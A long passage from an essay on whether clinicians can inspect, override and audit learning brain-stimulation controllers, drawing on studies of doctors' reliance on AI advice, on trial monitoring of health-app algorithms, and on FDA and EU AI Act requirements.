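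Sivaraman and colleagues learned more by having the clinicians think aloud. Seven of the 24 never let the advice affect a decision. Two accepted part of it every time, and three either accepted or rejected it whole. The other twelve did what the researchers call negotiating: they accepted some parts of a recommendation and changed or postponed others. One of them agreed with a small dose of vasopressor but would have given fluids first and waited a couple of hours to see whether they were enough.

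Negotiation can lead to a treatment that neither the system nor most doctors would have picked. In 36 of the decisions made with advice, clinicians departed from the choice of most senior doctors, but only six of those decisions fully matched the system's choice. A value table could help clinicians judge such compromises. Suppose T3P ranks 155 Hz with an amplitude of 2,000 first, and a neurologist worried about speech keeps the frequency but lowers the amplitude to 1,000. That setting has its own row in the table, so the neurologist can check its value before choosing it. The chart in the sepsis study showed only five of the 25 treatments, so a clinician who compromised may have had no value to check.

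Some clinicians also noticed that the options themselves were odd. One fluid level was 75 millilitres over four hours, which a clinician compared to "sprinkling water on her". This suggests that experts can spot a badly chosen list of options when it uses units they know. But it isn't clear how often they were right to reject the advice, because doctors don't agree on the best treatment for sepsis. Sivaraman and colleagues also deliberately picked cases where the system disagreed with most doctors.

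Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) ran a larger experiment with the original AI Clinician, reported in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. They asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe exact doses for 16 patients each. For each patient, the doctor saw either no extra information, the doses other doctors had prescribed, the system's doses, or the system's doses with a ranking of the most influential inputs. The system's advice changed the fluid dose by an average of 90 millilitres an hour on its own and 85 with the ranking. The change in vasopressor dose was the same in both cases.

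The doctors rated the explanations at about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and these ratings did not predict how closely they followed the explained advice. What clinicians, including those who use stimulators, say they need may therefore be a poor guide to which displays would change their decisions. The experiment counted changes in either direction from the usual dose, so it doesn't show whether the new doses were better.

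### Unsafe advice at a simulated bedside

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) gave 38 physicians some deliberately wrong advice to test whether they would catch the errors. The physicians treated a mannequin in a simulated intensive-care room in London. Each assessed six patients with sepsis, prescribed doses of two drugs, then saw a recommendation and could revise the prescription. Four of the recommendations were safe, and two were unsafe because they greatly over- or underdosed one or both drugs. The researchers then asked whether the physician would stop a machine that was about to deliver the recommended doses automatically. Of the questions in these studies, this is the closest to the decision a clinician would face with a stimulator.

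The physicians would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. About 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations would therefore have gone ahead. The paper's abstract gives a more favourable comparison, 92% against 29%, but the 92% includes physicians who only asked for a senior colleague's opinion, while the 29% does not.

These rates would look worse if unsafe advice were rare. In the simulation, a third of the advice was unsafe. If only one recommendation in 100 were unsafe and physicians behaved the same way, they would stop about eight unsafe recommendations and 287 safe ones out of every 1,000, so only about one stop in 36 would prevent harm. Physicians would probably also become less watchful if they rarely saw a dangerous recommendation, and a stimulator that worked well for months would give its clinician little practice at noticing faults.

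The simulation provides less evidence about the effect of explanations, because every recommendation came with four of them and there was no comparison without them. One explanation described in words how much higher the recommended dose's estimated value was than those of the alternatives, a difference a reader could calculate from a bandit's table. The others were the predicted change in mortality, a ranking of inputs and the most influential training examples.

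*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports where some of the physicians looked. The 19 with usable recordings fixed their gaze on the AI screen 704 times on average when the advice was safe and 962 times when it was unsafe. Fixations on the explanations rose only from 75 to 94, which was not a significant increase. The explanations may still have played a part, since the researchers calculated that 19 people were too few to detect such a difference. As in the 2023 experiment, the physicians' ratings of usefulness were a poor guide to their behaviour, because the ratings did not match how much they looked at each explanation.

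Festor and colleagues also report that the physicians didn't look back at the patient's monitor or chart more often after unsafe advice. Most likely they recognised an extreme dose straight away and didn't need to know how the system had arrived at it. A neurologist could probably reject 180 Hz at 5,000 in the same way, without a value table. A plausible setting that the controller had mistakenly valued highly would be harder to catch, but the unsafe doses in this experiment were too extreme to test that.

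Pressure from other people can also sway a clinician's decision. After one of the two unsafe recommendations, a researcher playing the nurse tried up to three times to change the physician's mind. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, gave in and allowed a recommendation they had meant to stop. With a stimulator, the pressure might come from a patient who likes a setting that the clinician distrusts.

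### Biased models and persuasive evidence

Explanations ought to be most useful when they reveal that a model has learned something wrong. In an experiment published in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this by asking 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure (Malcom and Smith, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*). Some of the AI advice they received came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, for instance to predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the areas of the chest X-ray that had driven the prediction.

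Without help, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Advice from the ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with heatmaps. Advice from the biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with heatmaps. This difference of 2.3 points (from unrounded figures) could easily be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. The heatmaps may have undone nearly two-thirds of the harm or added to it, but the study does show that they fell well short of removing it.

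Some heatmaps gave a clear clue by highlighting low bone density, which is common in people over 80 but is not evidence of pneumonia. To use the clue, a clinician had to notice it, understand what the heatmap was showing, and conclude that the model was relying on age. Clinicians faced a similar problem with the patient whose heartbeat triggered his stimulator, because someone had to recognise the peaks in the recording as a pulse.

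Supporting evidence can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions, first on their own. They then saw a language model's answer with passages from its sources, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

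The physicians' judgement of the sources went with a large difference in how they treated the advice:

| Situation | No source judged supportive | At least one judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, advice right: physician adopted it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Physician right, advice wrong: physician kept own answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

The bottom row shows over-reliance, which means following automated advice when it is wrong. When physicians thought a source supported a wrong answer, they abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues think a passage about the right disease or drug can make an answer look proven even when the passage doesn't prove it.

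The experiment cannot show that the sources caused this. Physicians rated the sources after seeing the model's answer, so some may have rated them highly because they already found the answer convincing. The bottom row also covers only 48 decisions. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to assign good, irrelevant and missing sources at random, as Chanda and colleagues suggest. The result is still a warning for anyone designing a stimulator's display, because a graph of falling beta power beside the top setting would look like evidence for that setting, even if beta power fell because the patient sat still after a walk.

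Insulin dosing is closer to stimulation, because the doctor adjusts a dose to keep a measured signal in range. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested eight clinicians on 40 hospital cases, using doses chosen by three specialists as the standard. The clinicians saw each case with no advice, with a deep network's recommended dose, and with that dose plus an explanation that the researchers had adjusted to fit medical knowledge.

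| | Average error (insulin units) | Confidence (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| Recommended dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| Recommended dose with explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

The recommended dose reduced the error, and adding explanations did not significantly reduce it further. With the full system, both more and less experienced clinicians were more confident than without advice, but only the less experienced ones were significantly more accurate. Confidence that rises faster than accuracy could be a problem if it makes a clinician less likely to check a device.

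He and colleagues then secretly replaced the explanation in ten cases with a false one, made by shuffling which inputs had which effects. The sepsis studies had not done this. With the false explanations, the benefit shrank and sometimes reversed, especially among junior doctors. However, their measure of benefit combines accuracy with confidence, so it doesn't distinguish doctors who were misled from those who saw that the explanation made no sense and reasonably became less confident.

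Results from medical imaging are similar. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of the studies it assessed (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a map of the pixels that influenced it. Adding the map did not improve accuracy significantly.

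### Models that are simple to begin with

A defender of bandits could fairly object that most of these experiments tested post-hoc explanations, such as heatmaps and input rankings, rather than readable models. A post-hoc explanation may not match what the model does. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper by Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), is one of the harshest recent attacks on such explanations, but it explicitly excludes models that people can understand directly. Rudin likewise criticises explained black boxes and recommends readable models instead. On this view, the disappointing results count against deep networks with explanations attached but have no bearing on T3P, which chooses from the same table that the clinician reads.

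The best test of this reply used members of the public rather than clinicians. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model was a simple weighted sum of either two inputs (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. Some participants saw the weights, and others saw only the predicted price. All of them saw the same predictions for the same apartments, so any difference in their behaviour had to come from the presentation.

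The first experiment had 1,250 participants. After ten practice apartments, they guessed what the model would predict for each new apartment, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. Two of the new apartments were unusual, with one bedroom and either two or three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced both far too high.

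People who saw the weights of the two-input model guessed its predictions best. This supports the first premise of the argument for bandits, that people can read a simple rule. But they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model without weights, even though following it more closely would have made them more accurate. For the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see a model's weights corrected its inflated price less than people who couldn't. A second experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices gave the same results.

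Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the display held so much information that people overlooked the odd apartment, and their next two experiments support this. In the third, participants estimated all the prices before they knew there would be a model, and then had a chance to revise. This allowed the researchers to calculate how much weight each person gave to the advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

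For example, a clinician who would have chosen 2.0 milliamps but settles on 2.5 after seeing a recommendation of 3.0 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Participants gave about the same weight to advice from the clear two-input model and the opaque eight-input one. Those who saw the model's internal weights were better at correcting its errors than similar participants had been in the first two experiments. In the fourth experiment, a note pointing out the unusual apartments almost eliminated the disadvantage of seeing the model's weights.

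The apartment model's mistake came from what it left out. Its weights were easy to read, but a reader had to notice that the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms didn't fit together. T3P's table similarly omits speech and the patient's medication, and a neurologist busy comparing 25 values might forget to ask about them. If the finding also applies to T3P, a display should flag rows based on one second of data. It might also prompt the neurologist to write down which setting they expect to be best before showing the ranking.

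This finding may not carry over to clinicians, who know far more about their patients than the participants knew about New York apartments. Professional knowledge can change how people respond to an explanation. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes a 2026 experiment by Xuhai Xu and colleagues that compared heatmaps, similar images and plain-language explanations for diagnosing skin conditions. The paper's title reports "divergent impacts" on clinicians and lay people. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) adds that explanations did more harm than good in some situations.

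Nobody seems to have repeated the apartment experiments in a clinical setting. The closest studies give people simple models but address other questions. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) compared an AI model with a clinical prediction rule, a simple score that doctors can calculate themselves. The 121 participants identified an average of 10% of infected patients with the rule and about 60% with the AI model's advice. A simple rule doesn't guarantee good decisions, but the two tools also gave different advice, so the gap can't be attributed to how readable each one was.

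In *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026), 18 clinicians compared the usability of pairs of short scoring systems for tasks such as predicting sepsis, without knowing which program had produced each one. The researchers did not plant errors for them to find. The sepsis study by Sivaraman and colleagues is a partial exception to the usual focus on complex models, because the ranked values came straight from the system's table. But the table depended on an automatic sorting of patients into 750 states, which was obscure enough to need its own post-hoc explanation.

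### Advice that waits and devices that act

In all these experiments, a recommendation had no effect until a person acted on it, whereas a stimulator delivers its choice unless someone intervenes. The seven clinicians in the sepsis study who ignored the system gave their own treatment, so a bad recommendation did no harm, but a neurologist who ignored a stimulator's value table would leave the patient on whatever setting the device had chosen.

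The AI Clinician also works at a slower pace than a stimulator. It makes a recommendation every four hours, so a doctor could in principle consider all six in a day, but could not consider every choice a stimulator makes. This could make a stimulator harder to accept. In *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues, 2026), 84% of participants on a panel of clinicians, patients, students and other staff at a Geneva hospital rated human review of automated decisions as critical.

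Checking a choice is also harder. Bjelogrlic and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when they made the advice easier to verify. Eleven of the clinicians in the sepsis study said they would want to examine the patient, for example by raising the patient's legs to see how the circulation responded. A neurologist can check a stimulation setting by watching the patient walk and talk, but the benefit may appear slowly, and a value table doesn't make this check easier.

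In some ways, a stimulator's decisions are easier to check than sepsis treatment. A neurologist reviewing a device has more time than a doctor treating sepsis, and can ask the patient how each week has been, replay the record, or try a suspect setting again. The error rates from intensive care therefore can't be applied directly to DBS, and it isn't clear whether they would be too high or too low.

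### Testing clinicians with faulty controllers

A direct test of premise 5 would give clinicians working controllers, some with planted faults, and measure whether they find and fix the faults. Like the apartment experiments, it should keep the behaviour the same and change only what people see. Engineers could build a readable controller and train a neural network to copy it until both chose the same setting in every test case. All clinicians would receive the same record of settings, brain signals and symptoms. One group would see only this record, a second would also see the value table, and a third would also see an input ranking and response curves for the network. If the second group found more faults than the first, the table would explain the difference.

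The faults should include some that the table reveals and some that it doesn't. These four come from problems described earlier:

| Planted fault | What the record would show | What the value table would show |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeats contaminate the beta signal | Regular peaks in the recording | Nothing unusual |
| A good setting had one unlucky second | The device never returns to that setting | A low value from a single trial |
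| The reward penalises current too little | Strong stimulation and slurred speech | Strong settings at the top |
| A restart erases a patient's ban | The rejected setting comes back | The rejected setting at the top again |

The table should help most with the unlucky second, because the record alone gives little reason to suspect it. It should help least with heartbeat contamination, and might do harm if a tidy ranking drew attention away from the recording, much as the visible weights seem to have distracted people from the extra bathrooms. For the network, an input ranking would probably put beta power first whether or not heartbeats had contaminated it.

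Clinicians would also need to see controllers without faults. Otherwise someone who distrusted every device would get a perfect score. A standard measure that allows for this is

d′ = z(share of faulty controllers flagged) − z(share of sound controllers flagged)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone who flags both kinds equally often scores zero. The physicians in Festor and colleagues' simulation, who stopped 83% of unsafe advice and 29% of safe advice, would score 0.95 + 0.55, or about 1.5, if their answers are pooled.

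The clinicians would then have to correct the fault, because the premise covers overriding a controller as well as inspecting it. Those with the table could edit a row or change a weight in the reward, while those with the network could add a cap or a filter, or ask an engineer to retrain it. Everyone could switch adaptation off. The researchers would run each corrected controller in a simulator for a simulated week and count the hours at harmful settings. Current brain models don't simulate speech or balance, so the researchers would have to write the side effects into each case, for example by making speech slur above a certain amplitude. They should also count the hours of useful adaptation lost, because switching adaptation off would remove any benefit along with every fault.

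The cases should arrive as they would in a clinic, with a three-month summary and perhaps a phone call from a patient who feels worse. Some faults should begin between reviews, so the researchers can measure how long the faults go unnoticed. Another group could receive false explanations of the network, as in the insulin study, to measure the harm a post-hoc explanation can do when it doesn't match the controller.

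The experiment would not have to be very large. Suppose clinicians find 60% of the faults from the record alone, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 75% with the table. The number of faulty cases that each group must judge is about

n = 7.85 × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25) / (0.75 − 0.60)²

which comes to roughly 150. If every clinician judges eight faulty controllers, and answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the number rises by a factor of 1.7, to about 255. That means 32 clinicians in each of the three main groups, or 96 in all, slightly more than the 86 doctors in the 2023 prescribing experiment. With 16 sound controllers added and five minutes for each case, a clinician would need about two hours.

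Patients could take part in a shorter version. They are the ones at home when a controller goes wrong, and they may respond to a display differently from clinicians.

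## Auditing a controller that keeps learning

Suppose a patient tells her neurologist in March that she could barely walk one evening in January. The neurologist needs an audit to establish what the controller did that evening, which software version it was running, what data it had, and whether the same data would lead to the same choices again. Inspecting T3P's value table won't explain the episode, because the device has updated the table every second since then, and neither will overriding today's setting.

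Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health*, use the term "deployment reproducibility" to mean that identical inputs and model states should give identical decisions. Researchers can check this by replaying the logged states. The paper's advice comes from trials of phone apps, and nobody seems to have published an audit of a brain stimulator that keeps learning.

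T3P's rule is far simpler than a deep network's, but its log has to hold more history than a frozen network's because T3P keeps changing inside the patient. An auditor of the frozen network needs only one copy of the weights and a record of the inputs.

### What the log has to hold

Ghosh and colleagues recommend logging every input, output, model state, update and source of randomness. For a bandit such as T3P, that would mean roughly the following.

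| Record | What an auditor could check with it |
|---|---|
| Software version, reward weights and scaling constants | Which rule was running |
| Time of each round, from the device's own clock | The order of events |
| Brain signal, or beta power with a measure of signal quality | Whether the reading came from the brain |
| Arm played, and the probability of playing it | Whether the choice followed the rule |
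| Random seed | Whether an odd choice was exploration or a bug |
| Reward, value table and trial counts | Whether the device learned correctly from the reading |
| Overrides, restarts, pauses and errors | Whether something other than the bandit set the current |

The seed is the number a program uses to generate its random choices. If T3P selects the setting ranked fourteenth, it may be exploring or may have a fault. An auditor who has the seed can repeat the random draw and find out which.

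An auditor could check everything the T3P bandit learns in a spreadsheet, because each value is an average of logged rewards. For a network that keeps learning, the log would also need the weights after every update, the past data used in each update and their order, and the state of the critics and of the program that adjusts the weights. Even then, small rounding differences between chips could make a rerun drift from the original, so it is safer to save the weights than to recompute them.

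Storage depends mostly on how often the network learns. At four bytes per number, the 125,001 parameters of Gao and colleagues' actor take up half a megabyte. Saving them every night for three months would take about 45 megabytes, but saving them every second would take 43 gigabytes a day. T3P's log, at perhaps 32 bytes a round, would come to about 250 megabytes in three months. The raw brain signal, at 1,000 samples a second and two bytes a sample, would fill nearly 16 gigabytes in the same period.

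Ghosh and colleagues warn that a device with little memory may have to compress or discard data, making it impossible to reconstruct its behaviour exactly. They suggest storing data on the device, uploading them while it charges or has Wi-Fi, and overwriting them only after the upload succeeds. A stimulator could also save the raw signal only during searches, when the controller learns most of its value table. At the same sampling rate, a 39-second search would take up 78 kilobytes.

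### A dead sensor in the log

This invented log shows the end of a T3P search in which the recording contact disconnects just before the last setting, "off". The rewards follow the published formula, using the amplitude divided by 5,000 as the current strength.

| Second | Setting | Chance of this choice | Beta power | Reward | Average for the setting | Range of raw signal (µV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
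| 21 | 155 Hz, 1,000 | First pass | 0.30 | −0.155 | −0.155 | 18 |
| 30 | 180 Hz, 5,000 | First pass | 0.27 | −0.294 | −0.294 | 17 |
| 31 | Off | First pass | 0.00 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 32 | Off | 81% | 0.00 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 33 | 155 Hz, 1,000 | 0.7% | 0.00 | 0.055 | −0.050 | 0 |
| 34 | Off | 86% | 0.00 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0 |

The program treats the missing signal as perfect suppression of beta. "Off" then earns 0.1, the highest reward the formula allows, so the bandit leaves the patient without stimulation. After an hour, someone who saw only the value table would see "off" ranked first, with about 3,600 trials, far more than any other setting.

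The auditor can find the fault quickly from the log. Beta power is exactly zero at two different settings, and the raw signal is flat, which never happens in a living brain. The auditor can delete every row from second 31 onwards and recalculate the table. "Off" then has no valid trial, and 155 Hz at 1,000 ranks first. Even without the beta column, the auditor could work out that a reward of 0.100 requires a beta reading of zero, because the reward formula is short. A heartbeat in the signal would be harder to find without the raw recording.

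The error would also persist after the fault ended. If the connection returned after an hour and "off" then earned its true reward of −0.53, the average for "off" would take another 19 minutes to fall below the runner-up's value of −0.050, unless a restart came first. A frozen network might also choose badly while the signal was flat, but it would not learn from the false readings.

### Why two health apps used simple models

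Simple bandits that learn during use have already run in medical trials, though they sent phone messages instead of electrical pulses. In one version of HeartSteps, the walking app described earlier, the algorithm decided five times a day whether to send an activity suggestion. It estimated the probability that a suggestion would do more good than harm, allowing for the annoyance of frequent messages, and sent one with roughly that probability. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) explains that the team chose a linear model with few inputs because step counts are noisy and users lose interest before a more complex algorithm could learn much.

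Oralytics is an app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth. Its main trial, described in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), enrolled 79 patients of dental clinics in Los Angeles between September 2023 and July 2024. Each patient took part for 70 days, and the algorithm decided twice a day whether to send them a prompt. Its linear model predicted the benefit of a prompt from the time of day, recent brushing, recent prompts and whether the patient had opened the app the day before.

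There were only 140 decisions per person, so the designers pooled everyone's data into one model, which they updated every Sunday. In a later simulation, pooling raised the average brushing score only from 69.4 to 69.7. Pooling also means one person's faulty toothbrush can slightly affect everybody's prompts. T3P learns from a single patient, so a bad sensor would harm only that patient, but no other data would dilute the error.

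The designers also needed an algorithm that could run unattended. US rules for publicly funded trials require researchers to register the treatment in advance, and the algorithm is part of the treatment, so nobody should adjust it by hand during the trial. An earlier paper, *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), says they kept the algorithm simple so that it would run stably on noisy, sparse data.

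These are good reasons for a simple model, but they differ from the one Gupta and colleagues give. Neither trial relied on clinicians to read the coefficients and correct them. Lei and colleagues wanted an interpretable policy for HeartSteps, but mainly so scientists could decide which measurements were worth collecting.

The designers don't seem committed to bandits either. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes plans for a HeartSteps trial with RLSVI, an algorithm that estimates longer-term rewards. The researchers give it a head start with data from a three-month cardiac rehabilitation trial that randomized participants twice a day to receive a suggestion or not. The case for the simplest possible model weakens once there are enough earlier data.

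### What went wrong in the trials

The Oralytics team planned for failures. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) sorts faults into three levels. Red faults harm participants' experience or ruin the data, yellow faults stop the algorithm from learning or personalising, and green faults only need recording so later analyses can allow for them. Red and yellow faults trigger an immediate email to the engineers. Staff also checked each day whether anyone was getting too many or too few prompts.

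The system had three fallbacks. Each morning the algorithm produced a schedule for the next 70 days, so a phone that couldn't get a new schedule could follow the last one. If the algorithm couldn't build a schedule, it decided each prompt at random with even odds. It stored damaged data but didn't learn from them.

*Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) reports the faults in Oralytics and MiWaves, an app meant to help young adults use less cannabis. In the MiWaves trial, 122 participants each used the app for 30 days.

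| Trial | Fault | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Oralytics | The algorithm's server went down twice, over four days in all | Phones followed their saved schedules |
| Oralytics | The algorithm lost its database three times | Coin-toss schedules; the team had not found the cause |
| Oralytics | Data requests exceeded a limit as more people joined | The algorithm left the affected data out of its learning |
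| Oralytics | Another program stopped waiting too soon for schedules | Some phones got blank schedules until the next business day |
| MiWaves | Staff removed fraudulent participants, but the algorithm still counted them | Some people got treatment meant for others, for up to a day |
| MiWaves | The computer ran out of memory | The algorithm crashed; engineers added memory and an alarm |

Almost all of these faults arose in servers, databases and messages between programs, not in the bandit's rule. Reading the rule would not have revealed them, and the same system would have had them with a deep network too. The closest exception is a bug in MiWaves that made the algorithm use the wrong time of day. Engineers corrected it during the trial and gave the new code its own version number, so an auditor can tell which decisions came from the faulty version.

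The monitoring worked well on the whole. The server failures affected 23 or 24 people on each of the four days, and everyone still had a schedule. But staff, not the automatic checks, noticed the blank schedules. The system also saved data incorrectly for seven of the 79 Oralytics participants, and the researchers had to exclude them from the analysis. The published list of faults dates five entries to November and December 2024, after the trial had ended. The year should presumably be 2023. A stimulator's log should take its dates from the device's clock rather than have someone type them in later.

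When step counts arrived late, the HeartSteps algorithm based its decision on an estimate. The system didn't log the estimates, and the real counts later overwrote them. Ghosh and colleagues report that nobody can now reconstruct some of those decisions. A stimulator could have the same problem if its software removed heartbeats from the stored recording after the controller had acted on the original signal, so the log should keep both the original and the cleaned recording.

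Liao and colleagues also used logs to find weaknesses in the algorithm. They plotted the estimated benefit of a suggestion against the probability of sending one for people in the HeartSteps pilot. For one person, the estimated benefit had fallen below zero, but the app still sent suggestions 20% to 40% of the time. For another, the benefit began to fall around July 10, but the probability only began to drop on July 16. The researchers then began revising the algorithm. This is probably the best evidence from these trials that a readable model helps people, in this case the engineers.

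### Checking whether the controller learned anything

An auditor may also want to know whether a controller learned a real difference between options or only followed noise. Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Did we personalize?* with data from HeartSteps. For 18 of the 63 users with enough data, the algorithm seemed to have learned something consistent, because its estimate favoured the same choice at least 90% of the time. The researchers then reran the algorithm on 500 simulated trials in which the suggestions had no effect.

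About 20% of these simulated trials produced at least as striking a count, so the total of 18 could easily be luck. The direction was more convincing, because the algorithm favoured sending suggestions for 17 of the 18 users and no simulated trial had that many. The team had also expected users' engagement with the app to help predict when a suggestion would work, but the evidence for this was no stronger than chance would produce.

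Trella and colleagues did the same for 16 situations in Oralytics. The algorithm had learned that a prompt helps in the evening when someone has brushed poorly, received few prompts and not opened the app the day before. For a similar situation in the morning, but with more prompts received, its estimate of the benefit rose over the trial, which looked like learning but could have been due to chance.

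A version of this test would suit T3P, which picks a best setting even when all 31 work equally well. If the rewards vary from second to second with a standard deviation of 0.04, the top-scoring of 31 equally good settings will score about 0.08 above average after one trial each. An auditor could simulate many such searches and check whether the top setting's lead in the real search was larger than in the simulated ones. T3P makes few random choices, so the simulation would have to vary the noise in the rewards more than the choices.

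The HeartSteps analysis also shows the limits of an incomplete record. The researchers reran the algorithm as designed, but the deployed version had sometimes used estimated data, and its rule for turning estimates into probabilities had changed partway through for a few users. They report an allowed probability range of 0.2 to 0.8, but the values in the earlier design paper imply 0.1 to 0.8. Without a record of versions, an auditor couldn't tell which range applied to which users.

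### From phone messages to brain stimulation

*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) notes that even HeartSteps, which sends people messages about walking, cannot explore freely, because too many messages make people stop paying attention. A brain stimulator has less room to explore, because a person can't ignore the current and a bad trial might cause slurred speech or a fall.

A stimulator would need different fallbacks from the coin toss. When the choice is between a message and no message, a random decision is harmless and keeps the data useful for research. A random draw from T3P's list could select the strongest current on it, so a stimulator should return to its fixed fallback setting instead. Trella and colleagues rated the mix-up of participants in MiWaves as a yellow fault, but a mix-up that made a stimulator deliver another patient's settings would be a red one.

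T3P also makes decisions much faster than Oralytics did, and would reach that whole trial's total of about 11,000 in three hours. Engineers could fix most of the apps' faults within a day or two, but a patient whose stimulation has stopped needs a remedy within minutes, so the device has to detect the fault and switch to its fallback automatically.

The apps also did most of their computing on remote servers, where storage is cheap and engineers can examine everything. Schopp and colleagues found four brain-device studies that proposed moving the computing to the cloud because implants have little memory and power. That would make logging easier, but the implant would still have to work safely when the connection failed.

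### US guidance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses devices like these mainly through non-binding guidance. Its 2023 guidance on physiologic closed-loop control covers devices that measure a signal from the body and adjust treatment automatically, as adaptive DBS does. In it, the FDA recommends that manufacturers analyse what happens when the sensor, algorithm or treatment delivery fails, define a fallback mode, and test whether users can follow what the device is doing and take over.

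A second FDA guidance, finalised in December 2024, covers planned changes to devices that use AI. The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" stating what will change, how it will test each change, and what the risks are. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The plan can include changes that the device makes automatically and changes that differ between patients.

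It isn't clear whether updates to T3P's running averages would count as changes to the device or as its normal operation. Either way, a manufacturer would have to say what learning can and can't alter. For T3P, this would mean specifying the restart rule that the published pseudocode omits. For a network, it would mean describing how retraining works and which tests each new set of weights must pass.

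In 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published guiding principles on transparency. They advise manufacturers to tell users about a device's purpose, performance and limitations, and about its logic when that information is available, which leaves room for models whose logic nobody can explain.

Under another US test, set out in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises health professionals is not a medical device if, among other conditions, the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. The test decides only whether advisory software escapes device regulation, though people sometimes cite it as if it required readable algorithms. It doesn't apply to an implant that reads a brain signal and delivers current on its own, which is a medical device however clear its rule is. It might be relevant to a separate program that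 suggested settings to a neurologist, but such a program would probably fail another of the conditions if it analysed brain signals.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act's requirements come closer to a duty to make controllers auditable. For high-risk systems, Article 12 requires automatic logging of events over the system's lifetime. Article 13, which Schopp and colleagues cite as a reason for explainable AI, requires enough transparency for users to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately, along with instructions that describe its limits. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, watch for over-reliance, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely.

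These duties do not yet apply to stimulators. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in The National Law Review (July 2026), reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Until then, manufacturers still have to meet the EU's medical device rules.

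The Act would probably treat T3P and a deep network alike, because both work out how to act from data. Medtronic's threshold controller may fall outside the Act's definition of AI, since people write its whole rule by hand. A manufacturer that wanted to avoid these duties would therefore gain more by removing the learning than by replacing a network with a bandit.

None of these US or EU documents requires a simple model. A manufacturer could try to satisfy them with a deep network by limiting the current, keeping good logs, providing a way to stop the device and testing each version. A simple bandit rule would make some of this easier, since an engineer can recalculate its value table from the log in minutes. But a frozen network with logs of the signal, the version and the restarts would be easier to audit than a bandit without them.
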